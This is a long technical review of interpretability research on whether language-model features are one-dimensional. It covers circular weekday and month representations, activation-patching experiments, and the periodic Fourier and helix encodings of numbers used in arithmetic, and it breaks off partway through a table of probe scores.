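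The heptagon also shows a gap between the exact definition and the scores. The formula for a mixture requires only one line that holds some of the points. Any finite set of points is therefore a mixture, including the perfect heptagon, for which w = 2/7. The paper also describes a mixture in words, as two parts that cannot be active at the same time. The heptagon does not meet this stricter condition, because all seven points would have to lie on two perpendicular lines, and two lines hold at most four of them. The weekday ring therefore counts as irreducible only under the verbal description or as a matter of degree.

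The degree has no agreed cutoff either. In its tests on artificial data, the paper calls a cloud with 64% of its points in the best band a likely mixture and a cloud with 18% an unlikely mixture. The captions describe another cloud, which scored 26%, both as an irreducible feature and as a likely mixture. One of these descriptions is presumably a mistake, but a perfect heptagon would score higher than 26%.

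### How the GPT-2 clusters scored

The authors applied both scores to the 1,000 clusters of dictionary elements from GPT-2. A cluster's rebuilt activations usually have more than two dimensions, and searching over all their rotations would be slow, so the authors projected the activations onto principal components 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. They scored each plane and averaged the results. This approximates the definition, which calls for the best split of the whole space.

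Most GPT-2 clusters scored badly. According to Feucht's notes, the separability index (S) was mostly below 0.2 and the mixture index (M) mostly above 0.4. Engels and colleagues ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M). A cluster at those two limits would score 0.12, compared with 1.39 for a perfect heptagon in its own plane. They also tried ranking the clusters on each index separately and taking the minimum of the two positions.

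| Cluster | Rank by S × (1 − M) | Rank by the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 9 | 8 |
| Months | 28 | 105 |
| Years of the 20th century | 15 | 12 |

By the main score, all three clusters rank in the top 3% of the 1,000. This is good evidence that the scores detect the kind of shape the authors were looking for, but weaker evidence that the rings are special, because the authors had already chosen these clusters for looking like rings. The months cluster's rank also depends heavily on how the two indices are combined. A high score does not guarantee an obvious meaning, since the clusters near the top include one for the word "such" and one for "B".

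Averaging separability over planes probably lowered the rings in the ranking. A ring usually lies in the plane of components 2 and 3, and in the other three planes it appears from the side or not at all. For example, a cluster containing a perfect ring might have a separability of 1.95 in one plane and 0.2 in the other three. Its average would be 0.64, so it would rank below a cluster with a separability of 0.7 in all four planes.

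### One ring or seven days

A more serious problem is that the index depends on which plane the researcher chooses. A one-hot code for weekdays is clearly a mixture, with an index of 6/7. When its seven points are projected onto the right plane, they form a regular heptagon and the index drops to 2/7. The days are still seven separate features, but the projection has discarded the dimensions that kept them apart. The definition allows rotations and shifts within the chosen space but has no rule for choosing that space.

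A flat ring and a one-hot code are in fact two ends of one scale. Give day k six coordinates, made of three pairs of waves:

A₁·(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), A₂·(cos 4πk/7, sin 4πk/7), A₃·(cos 6πk/7, sin 6πk/7).

If A₂ and A₃ are zero, the days form a flat ring. If all three sizes are equal, every day is equally far from every other, as in a one-hot code. Real rings lie in between, like the rippled weekday ring that Modell and colleagues found in Mistral.

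For noise-free points, even the smallest ripples change the result. Once A₂ and A₃ are above zero, for any six of the days there is a direction in the six-dimensional space that gives zero for those six and not for the seventh. The band's width depends on the spread along that same direction, so the index over the full space is 6/7 however small the spread is. In real activations, noise can hide a small enough ripple. Whether the ring counts as irreducible then depends on the ripples' size relative to the noise, which the scores for separate planes do not measure. In a related warning, Anthropic's Chris Olah wrote in his 2024 note that when a shape looks clean in its first few principal components, the remaining components may be essential to the geometry, even though it is tempting to treat them as noise.

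Later layers could also treat even a perfectly flat ring as seven separate features. A neuron whose weights point towards Monday receives an input of 1.00 on Monday and 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday. With a threshold of 0.7, it responds only to Monday. Seven such neurons would turn the ring back into a one-hot code, and the ring's shape does not rule this out. Gupta and colleagues later found that the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B behave much like seven discrete states.

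Engels and colleagues accept that their representations of the days of the week form clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. They reply that their definition does not require continuity, though continuity would lower the mixture index and make the ring look more like a single feature. That reply is fair, but in an appendix they explain the mixture condition by saying that a truly multi-dimensional feature should spread through its whole plane without concentrating in any region. Seven tight clusters do not fit that description. The mixture index does not detect this concentration because it only checks straight bands.

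Olah also asks whether one set of directions describes such a shape more naturally than any other. The seven directions of the days are an obvious choice for seven tight clusters, but an unbroken circle has no obvious choice because all directions on it are equally good.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a theory in which all features are one-dimensional. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K such features and prove that, under certain conditions, no other equally economical description exists. The theorem doesn't settle the question for weekdays, because a flat weekday ring breaks two of its conditions. First, every combination of K features must occur in some input, but a token hardly ever names both Monday and Tuesday. Second, any small group of feature directions must be clearly independent, but in a plane any third direction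 is a weighted sum of two others. A ring with large enough ripples could meet the second condition, though not the first.

Their experiments suggest a more useful test. They trained SAEs of increasing size on two embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 elements had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with about 131,000 elements. Making the same comparison for weekdays would help to distinguish the two descriptions. Engels and colleagues noticed that an SAE trained on an unbroken circle has no natural positions for its elements, so the elements should move as the SAE grows. If the weekdays form seven tight clusters instead, the elements should stay in place.

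### Order and distance

Neither index depends on which point represents which day, so the test ignores the calendar order that makes the ring striking. If a model placed the days around the heptagon in the order Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Tuesday, Friday, Wednesday, Saturday, both scores would be the same. Seven random points in a plane would often score just as well.

Jake Mendel argued in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) that the order of the days around the ring is much more interesting than their similarity or the subspace they share. Someone who tried to rebuild a model's activation space knowing every feature and when it is active, but who chose the feature directions at random, would get the right features without the ring. On this view, describing the ring as seven separate features would still leave unexplained why Tuesday lies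 between Monday and Wednesday. Mendel thinks that superposition needs either an additional theory of where features lie or a replacement.

Modell and colleagues define a feature in a way that includes this kind of structure, as a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance between every two of them. A feature with a single value is atomic, a discrete set with distances measured along a tree is hierarchical, and a circle with distances measured along its arc is continuous. A discrete set of seven days with distances measured around the week also fits the definition, so the days can have a circular order without anything existing between them. A shuffled ring would have the wrong distances. However, the definition excludes very little. Latitude and longitude together form a metric space, so they would count as one feature, which Engels and colleagues wanted to avoid. The two definitions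 serve different purposes, and for weekdays the distances seem more informative to test.

### The change of title

The paper first appeared as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The version published at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, is titled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The added word clarifies which of the two meanings of "linear" the authors dispute.

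The new title also fits the evidence better. Both conditions concern the shape of a point cloud in a space that is already flat. They do not test linearity in Olah's sense, so even a perfect score would support only a claim about the number of dimensions.

### A definition based on use

The authors list as a limitation that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based". They had considered an alternative based on the model's behavior. Given a set of prompts, such as 49 weekday sums, a subspace of the activations is a representation space if, for every pair of prompts, patching the subspace in one prompt with its values from the other makes the model give the other prompt's answer. The whole activation space always qualifies, so the subspace of interest is the smallest one that does. If it has more than one dimension, the representation is multi-dimensional.

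On a flat ring, changing one dimension would probably not be enough to turn one day into another. Monday is at (1.00, 0.00) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Replacing only Monday's first coordinate with Wednesday's gives (−0.22, 0.00), a point near the centre that corresponds to no day.

Engels and colleagues decided against this definition because it needs prompts chosen in advance, while the statistical scores can rank a whole dictionary without them. As a result, GPT-2's weekday cluster ranks ninth out of 1,000 even though the model gets only 8 of the 49 weekday sums right, about as many as by guessing.

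## Changing the model's answer by editing the ring

A ring can appear in a model's activations without affecting anything the model writes. To find out whether the weekday and month rings do, Engels and colleagues needed a task that depends on the day or month, so they wrote two sets of prompts:

- "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is"
- "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is"

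The weekday set combines seven days with offsets of one to seven, making 49 prompts. The month set combines twelve months with offsets of one to twelve, making 144. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The researchers took the highest-scoring day name, or month name for the month set, as the model's answer and ignored all other tokens.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
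|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 does no better than guessing, although it contains both rings. The two larger models can do the calendar sums but fail when the same sums are written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡". *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in Llama-3.1-8B for the moduli 7, 12 and 24. The models therefore don't seem to do calendar sums by applying a general skill at modular arithmetic.

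The scores also depend on the model version and the wording. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, used nearly the same prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, which got 86% of the weekdays and 95% of the months right. Feucht and colleagues asked the same model questions such as "what day is three days after Friday?", and it got 92% of the weekdays and 82% of the months right.

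Most of Mistral's errors, which Engels and colleagues list in an appendix, were one step too early. Among the prompts it got wrong, it answered one month too early on 17 of 19 month prompts and one day too early on 13 of 18 weekday prompts. It failed on all seven prompts with an offset of seven days, where the correct answer is the day in the prompt. These errors suggest a calculation that follows calendar order but tends to stop one step short, as when someone counts the starting day as day one.

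Llama's weekday errors look different. All 20 of its wrong answers were Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. For example, it gave Tuesday as the day after Thursday. This looks more like a bias towards those names than an arithmetic error, and it may be why Llama did so much worse on weekdays than on months.

### How the edit works

The experiment is a form of activation patching. The researchers take a prompt such as "Two days from Monday is", change the activation at the token "Monday" to move it to Thursday's position on the ring, and let the model continue. If later layers use the ring to identify the day, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

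Let x be the activation at the day token at one layer, x̄ its average over all 49 prompts, and c(k) = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) the point on the circle for day k. The edit has four steps.

1. Apply PCA to the 49 activations and keep the top five components. A matrix W converts each activation into these five numbers.
2. Fit a circular probe, a matrix P that turns the five numbers into two. The fit makes P·W·x as close as possible to c(k), where k is the day in the prompt, by minimising the sum of the squared distances.
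3. Choose a different day k′ and calculate how far its circle point is from the point for the average activation, c(k′) − P·W·x̄.
4. Convert this shift back into activation space and add it to the average:

x_new = x̄ + Wᵀ · P⁺ · (c(k′) − P·W·x̄).

P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which finds the smallest change in the five components that produces a given shift on the circle. Wᵀ then turns those five numbers back into a full activation. In words, the new activation is the average one plus the smallest change, within the five components, that moves the probe's output to the chosen day. Applying the probe to x_new gives exactly c(k′). (The formula printed in the paper subtracts x̄ itself from the circle point, but one has thousands of numbers and the other two, so the researchers presumably mean P·W·x̄.)

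Step 1 guards against overfitting. Mistral's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a probe with 4,096 weights per coordinate could map 49 activations to almost any 49 points, even if the activations didn't form a ring. Five components give the probe much less freedom, but if all five tracked the day, it could still come close to arranging seven days in any order. A good fit is therefore more convincing for the twelve months than for weekdays. For weekdays, a useful control would be to fit the probe to a shuffled week and see whether the edits still worked.

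### Why the rest is averaged out

The new activation contains nothing from the original one, because the formula starts from x̄ instead of x. The researchers explain that the model also uses other parts of the activation to answer. If they changed only the ring, those parts would still encode Monday while the ring encoded Thursday, and the edit would have a weaker effect. Replacing everything outside the ring with its average removes the competing information. The average includes each day equally often, so it is not biased toward any of them.

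The edit leaves the offset unchanged because the word "two" has its own token earlier in the prompt, and later layers can still use that token.

Because the edit averages out everything except the ring, it tests only whether the ring is sufficient. If the model answers Saturday after the edit, the ring's two coordinates are enough to give the later layers the starting day. In an unedited run, other parts of the activation may also carry that information, and the reason for averaging suggests that they do. Testing whether the ring is necessary would require erasing only the ring and leaving everything else unchanged.

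The edit is also more demanding than ordinary patching, which copies an activation from a second run along with everything else it contains. In the edit itself, the researchers supply only the label "Thursday" and its ideal point on the circle, without using any activation from a Thursday prompt.

### Results by layer

For each weekday prompt, Engels and colleagues edited the ring to represent each of the six other days, which gave 294 edits per layer. Doing the same with the eleven other months for each month prompt gave 1,584. To score an edit, they took the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day or month, so a strongly negative number means the edit worked.

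They compared the edit with three baselines, which replaced

- the whole activation with the one from a prompt that named the new day,
- only the five principal components with those from such a prompt, and
- the whole activation with the average over the task.

Replacing the whole activation transfers everything the model has stored at that token about the new day, so it is a natural benchmark. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, editing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and in some cases it worked better than replacing all five components. The comparison with the five components may be a little unfair, because that baseline, as the paper describes it, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and that part can still encode the original day.

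The results were stronger for weekdays than for months, possibly because neighbouring months are closer together, so the later layers need a more precise position to tell months apart. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart, compared with 0.87 for neighbouring days.

The paper's error bars are probably too small, because they are calculated as if the 294 weekday edits were separate measurements. The edited activation depends only on the new day, so changing Monday to Thursday produces nearly the same run as changing Friday to Thursday when the offset is the same. There are therefore only about 49 distinct runs, one for each combination of new day and offset. This matters little for the main result, because the effect in early layers is large, but small differences between methods are less reliable.

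The effect fades around layers 15 to 17. To find out why, the researchers patched the output of each attention block and MLP separately, at every token and layer, using 40 pairs of prompts that differed only in the day or only in the offset. At first the important MLPs were at the day and offset tokens. Attention then copied the information to the last token of the prompt, where further MLPs processed it and the model produces its answer. Changing the original information after this copying has little effect.

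Haim and McNamee found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen 2.5 7B without using a circle. To change January to February, for example, they subtracted January's centroid from the activation and added February's. This worked at the month token in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, a somewhat later cutoff than Engels and colleagues found. In the remaining third, they had to edit the last token, using centroids for the predicted month.

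The difference between two months' centroids includes everything that usually distinguishes those months, so changing a model's answer does not require a ring. Engels and colleagues found, more specifically, that editing two coordinates in early layers changes the answer nearly as much as editing the whole activation.

Another of Haim and McNamee's experiments is harder to reconcile with that. They turned the whole activation at the month token to point in the average direction for a different month, without changing its length, and found this largely ineffective at every layer. They measured the angle from the origin of activation space, so it is not the angle around the ring. Still, the average direction for February ought to include February's place on the ring, so one would expect the edit to work in early layers.

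The circular probe is also limited as evidence about the rings from the dictionary search. Engels and colleagues fitted it to the task's prompts, with the right days as labels, so it could have found a different plane from the one that the search found in ordinary text. When they projected Mistral's weekday prompts onto the search's plane, the days also formed a circle, which suggests that the two planes are related but does not show that later layers read the day from the search's plane.

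### Moving to other points in the plane

The edits described so far always placed the activation at one of seven points on the circle. To see how the answer depends on position more generally, Engels and colleagues tried points throughout the plane at layer 5 of Mistral. They replaced c(k′) in the formula with

(r cos θ, r sin θ)

and varied the radius r from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and the angle θ in 100 equal steps. This gives 2,100 combinations for each offset, nearly all of them unlike anything the task's prompts produce. For each one they recorded which day had the highest score. They ran the sweep for several offsets between two and five.

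The angle determined the answer, so the researchers conclude that Mistral uses the ring as a two-dimensional representation with the day encoded in the angle. The result rules out some simpler possibilities. For instance, if later layers used only the horizontal coordinate, the answers would form vertical stripes across the plane, and Tuesday and Sunday would be indistinguishable because they have the same horizontal coordinate.

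The sweep does not rule out seven separate directions, however. Later layers could still have one detector pointing towards each day, with the strongest response deciding which day it is. The response of day k's detector to a point at radius r and angle θ is

r · cos(θ − 2πk/7).

Changing the radius r multiplies all seven detectors' responses by the same factor, so the angle θ alone determines which detector responds most strongly. Seven detectors would divide the plane into seven wedges, and so would a model that measured the angle directly. The experiment therefore doesn't settle Olah's question of whether the ring is one feature or seven.

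Recording only the winning day also hides how the scores change between days. They could change gradually as the angle moves from Monday to Tuesday, or stay almost constant and then jump. Gupta and colleagues measured this in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the scores change in steps, with seven stable spokes running outward from the centre. To look for positions between days, Engels and colleagues instead used prompts such as "very early on Monday", which shifted the activations slightly towards the neighbouring day.

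### A second ring for the answer

The edits change the representation of the day named in the prompt. The model must also encode the day it is about to give as its answer, and the patching results suggest that it does so at the last token in the second half of the layers. Plotting the top two principal components there shows no obvious ring. Engels and colleagues suspected that information about the input day and the offset was obscuring a ring, so they removed that information with a method they call explanation via regression.

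The method treats an activation as a sum of contributions. For a prompt with input day a and offset b, the assumed form is

activation = f(a) + g(b) + remainder.

A linear regression estimates a separate vector f(a) for each of the seven days and g(b) for each of the seven offsets. Subtracting both leaves a remainder that can depend only on how the day and the offset combine. When the researchers applied PCA to this remainder at layer 25 of Mistral, the 49 prompts formed a clear circle, arranged by answer.

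The subtraction should not distort the part that encodes the answer, because each input day occurs with all seven offsets and so leads to each answer exactly once. The average over the prompts for one day therefore includes all seven answers equally, and subtracting it removes nothing that distinguishes them. The same holds for each offset.

The circle's relation to Mistral's performance is less clear, because the paper arranges the prompts by the correct answer but Mistral answers 18 of the 49 incorrectly. Perhaps layer 25 represents the correct day on some of those 18, but the last few layers fail to turn it into the right word.

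The same regression helps show where the model combines the day with the offset. In Llama 3 8B, the attention head with the largest effect on weekday sums is in layer 17. The input day and the offset, each contributing separately, account for 98% of the variance in its output. Adding the answer as a third variable raises that only to 99%, as expected if the head copies the inputs without combining them. For a head in layer 31, adding the answer raises the figure from 37% to 78%, but the model has already computed the answer by then.

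Engels and colleagues conclude from results like these that MLPs, rather than attention, do the combining. They write that the answer adds almost no explanatory power for the important heads before layer 25. This is slightly overstated, since their results for months include a head in layer 19 for which adding the answer raises the figure from 40% to 66%. Their claim still seems right for most of the heads they list.

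### From the input to the sum

On their conference poster, Engels and colleagues summarise the edits as "Yes, the circle is causal!" This is a fair summary for the ring at the input token, which carries the prompt's day or month in a form that later layers use. In the paper, they go further and call the circular features "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". The edits do not establish that, because they change only the input to the calculation.

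Suppose a model is asked which day comes two days after Monday, and Monday's point on the ring is replaced with Thursday's. The answer would change from Wednesday to Saturday if the model identified the day from the ring and then looked up the answer in a memorised table of 49 sums. It would also change to Saturday if the model converted Thursday to the number 4, added 2 and converted 6 back to a day, or if it rotated Thursday's point by two sevenths of a circle. All three procedures pass the test, but only rotation uses the ring to add.

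Engels and colleagues suggest that the ring for the answer may come from a procedure like the clock or pizza algorithm in the later MLPs. They did not find a small set of neurons that carries out the clock algorithm, which they list as a limitation. The ring for the answer is also weak evidence for such a procedure, because a model that worked out "Saturday" by any method might place it on a ring, for the same statistical reasons that it places the names of the days on one in ordinary text.

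A better test is whether the ring for the answer appears at the last token as soon as the answer does, as it should if the model adds by rotation. Feucht and colleagues fitted circular probes throughout Llama-3.1-8B and recovered the ring for the input day or month at its own token across layers. At the last token, they could not reliably recover a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although their interventions showed the answer emerging by layer 18. They conclude that the model adds ordinary numbers in base 10 and then converts the sum to a day or month.

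## Periodic representations of numbers

If Llama adds ordinary numbers on the way to a day or month, then its representation of numbers matters as much as its ring of weekdays. Numbers are also periodic in language models, but each one lies on several circles at once. A Fourier feature with period T places the number n at

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T).

At period 10, a full turn takes ten steps, so 4, 14 and 24 share a point and the circle encodes the last digit. At period 2, even numbers share one point and odd numbers share the opposite one. At period 100, the angle gives the rough size of a two-digit number.

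The table shows how far apart two pairs of numbers are on circles of radius 1.

| Period | Distance from 14 to 15 | Distance from 14 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.62 |

Short periods place neighbouring numbers far apart on the circle, so a little noise could turn 14 into 15 at period 100 but not at period 2. But short periods can't separate 14 from 24, because ten steps make a whole number of turns at periods 2, 5 and 10. At period 20, ten steps make half a turn, which puts 14 at 252° and 24 at 72°. Long periods give a number's rough size and short ones refine it to an exact value, as the hour and minute hands of a clock do for the time. Even all six periods together can't distinguish 14 from 114, because each of them divides 100.

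Periods 2 and 5 help by pushing neighbouring points further apart, as the ripples in the weekday ring do, even though the last digit already determines both.

### Rough size and last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) published an early study of how language models use these features to add numbers, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, to add two numbers of up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. They also converted the activations at intermediate layers directly into predictions. Those from layers 20 to 30 were rarely correct but often within 10 of the answer.

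The researchers then measured how the output of each attention block and MLP changed the scores of the possible answers. For "Put together 15 and 93", most MLPs raised the scores of numbers near 108, but the one in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, showed peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. To test whether the model needed these waves, the researchers removed either the fast ones (periods of about 10 or less) or the slow ones.

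| Removed from | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLPs mainly determined the rough size of the answer, and attention contributed heavily to the last digit. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Removing fast waves from attention caused errors smaller than 6. These roles overlap, because removing the fast waves from both the MLPs and attention hurt performance far more than removing them from attention alone.

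The features came from pre-training on text. A GPT-2 small trained from scratch on the same sums reached only 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% in all five runs when Zhou and colleagues gave it the number vectors from a pre-trained model and kept them fixed.

The evidence for models without fine-tuning is weaker. GPT-J and Phi-2 showed similar periods when the prompt included four worked examples. For the closed models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, the researchers could examine only the wrong answers. Most were off by a multiple of 10, but column addition with one wrong digit would often produce the same errors.

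### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models added pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. In GPT-J, the activations for these numbers had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They also had a first principal component that rose almost in a straight line with the number. The researchers combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation at the token for a:

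activation(a) = C · B(a), where
B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)].

The periods T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix that linear regression fits to the activations. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, a circle stretched out along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the four-period version a generalised helix. One of its nine components, the sine for period 2, is zero for every whole number. They chose period 100 partly because it was prominent in the data and because people write numbers in base 10.

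To test whether GPT-J uses the helix to compute a + b, researchers took a prompt with a different first number and replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's approximation of the activation for a. They then measured how much the logit of a + b rose. At the best layer for each method, the true activation for a raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, the first nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix by 3.09. The helix's four circles without its straight line raised it by 6.83, so the line adds fairly little.

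The controls are stronger than those for the weekday ring. The helix still beat the principal components on numbers left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no useful effect. Removing only the helix's directions from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. This is evidence that the helix is necessary as well as nearly sufficient, at least for addition in GPT-J.

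The principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks. The gap was clear for multiplying by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16) and small for solving x − a = 0 (4.77 against 4.56). GPT-J's first principal component also jumps at 100, so the helix fit may not carry over to three-digit numbers.

### Does the model rotate the helix?

Kantamneni and Tegmark go on to claim that all three models add with the clock algorithm, the rotation procedure from the toy networks. In GPT-J, they describe four stages:

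1. The tokens for a and b each hold a helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

There is good evidence that GPT-J uses a helix to add two numbers, a and b. At some layers, a helix for a + b with nine components reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the addition prompts, and their inputs followed waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing those inputs with formulas built from the waves preserved about 75% of the performance.

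The evidence for rotation itself is much weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines that rotation requires. Like the ring for the answer in calendar sums, a helix for a + b does not prove rotation, because it could hold a sum computed by any method. The evidence is weakest for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b had less effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses modified or additional algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design that multiplies two signals together.

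GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with it representing numbers on a helix. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Numbers that differ by 10 share the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the period-100 circle and the straight line separate them. The researchers checked whether failures to carry caused the answers that were 10 too low, and found no sign that they did.

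They also suggest that a model uses circles, when it could add along a line, because short periods protect against small errors in position. On a line, a tiny error is enough to give the wrong number. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time on these sums.

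### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe a representation with a separate circle for each decimal digit. They started from the errors Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100, which suggests a wrong digit more than a slightly wrong quantity.

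They then fitted a circular probe to each digit of the numbers up to 2,000. On held-out numbers, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards. Accuracy in most other bases was no higher than about 20%. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a digit code is unsurprising there. Llama's result is more interesting because its tokenizer has a single token for each number up to 999.

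The causal evidence is modest. Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and asked Llama for the number plus zero. Llama gave the exact intended answer only 10 to 15% of the time, though that is far above the 0.1% expected by chance. About half the answers were close to the intended one. Levy and Geva also had to scale up the edit by a factor of 19, and they acknowledge that the model may represent the same number in other ways.

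The digit code and the helix overlap almost completely. The last digit's circle is the helix's period-10 circle, and the tens digit's circle is a stepped version of the helix's period-100 circle. In a pure digit code, the numbers 10 to 19 share one point on the tens circle, and 20 is 36° further on. On the helix's period-100 circle, each number is 3.6° past the one before.

A probe can hardly distinguish a circle for the tens digit from a circle with period 100. If the period-100 circle is rotated back by 16.2°, every number from 0 to 99 lies within 16.2° of the correct point for its tens digit. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so without noise, rounding to the nearest one always gives the right digit. One would therefore expect a probe to read the tens digit successfully from either code. To distinguish the codes, one would have to check whether 19 lies closer to 10 or to 20 on the circle.

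### Addition by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give an account that is harder to reconcile with the clock algorithm. They studied arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to answer most arithmetic problems correctly. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. For "226 − 68", several such neurons each slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer.

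An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. A neuron counted as a match if its overlap with a rule exceeded 0.6, a fairly generous threshold. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

The disagreement is partly about the level of description. A neuron that responds to even answers implements a narrow rule, but it also reads the period-2 feature. A neuron for answers ending in 4 reads the period-10 feature, and one for answers between 150 and 180 could be reading a feature with a long period. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter and describe them as one part of a more complex mechanism.

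The accounts do conflict over how the rules fit together. If a model uses the clock algorithm, its neurons should form one scheme that treats all pairs of numbers alike, whereas rules learned piecemeal could have gaps and exceptions. Both accounts explain most of the important neurons' behaviour but leave a substantial part unexplained, so neither rules out the other. The answer may also differ between models. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that the neurons Nikankin studied in Llama 3 8B include patterns unlike those they had seen in GPT-J. For Llama, I am more confident in the periodic representation than in any particular account of how the model uses it to add.

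### Why different models share the same periods

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every pre-trained model it examined. The models ranged from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 and included non-transformers and older word embeddings. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

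A peak in the Fourier transform is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. It shows that the average vectors for different last digits differ, but says little about how widely individual numbers scatter around those averages. Fu and colleagues prove this with an artificial code that gives each number one coordinate:

e(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (n without its last digit).

Let A be 5. If B is 0.03, then 14 is at 20.03, 24 is at 20.06 and 15 is at 25.03, so numbers with the same last digit cluster together. If B is 31, then 14 is at 51, 15 is at 56 and 24 is at 82, and the last digits are thoroughly mixed along the line. The peak at period 10 is equally high in both cases, but for the numbers up to 999, a linear probe can recover the last digit almost perfectly when B is 0.03 and can't exceed 10.9% accuracy, barely above guessing, when B is 31.

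The same gap appeared in networks they trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text, each with roughly 300 million parameters or fewer. They scored probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The transformer scored 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, had a higher peak at period 10 but scored near 0. Adding shortcut connections like those that make up a transformer's residual stream raised the LSTM's score to 39.

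Fu and colleagues changed the training text to find where the usable structure comes from. When they replaced every number with a random one drawn at the original frequencies, the peaks remained but the transformer's score fell to chance. When they moved realistic sequences of numbers into unrelated texts, the score fell from 85 to 29. When they stopped the numbers in a text from interacting with one another without changing the surrounding words, it fell to 45. The model evidently learns about each number from both the surrounding words and the other numbers nearby, much as it can learn the order of the months from seasonal words.

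Training on sums alone can also produce the periods, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. If each token holds three digits, adding long numbers means finding each output token modulo 1,000, and the network learns periods 2, 5 and 10. If every number fits into one token, the task does not require modular arithmetic, and the results varied with the training method and the random starting point.

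The remainders that networks learn also depend on the number base. Networks trained on sums in base 15 learned the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues say this is because 16, unlike 10 or 15, is not a product of two numbers without a common factor, but one failed base is weak evidence for that explanation.

### Decimal and calendar periods

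These results imply that a model trained on ordinary text should favour periods that suit decimal notation over calendar periods. Linear probes on the number vectors of three pre-trained models mostly support this. The probes predict the remainder for each divisor, and their scores again run from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

| Divisor | GPT-2 | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
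| 3 | −4 | 100 | 99 |
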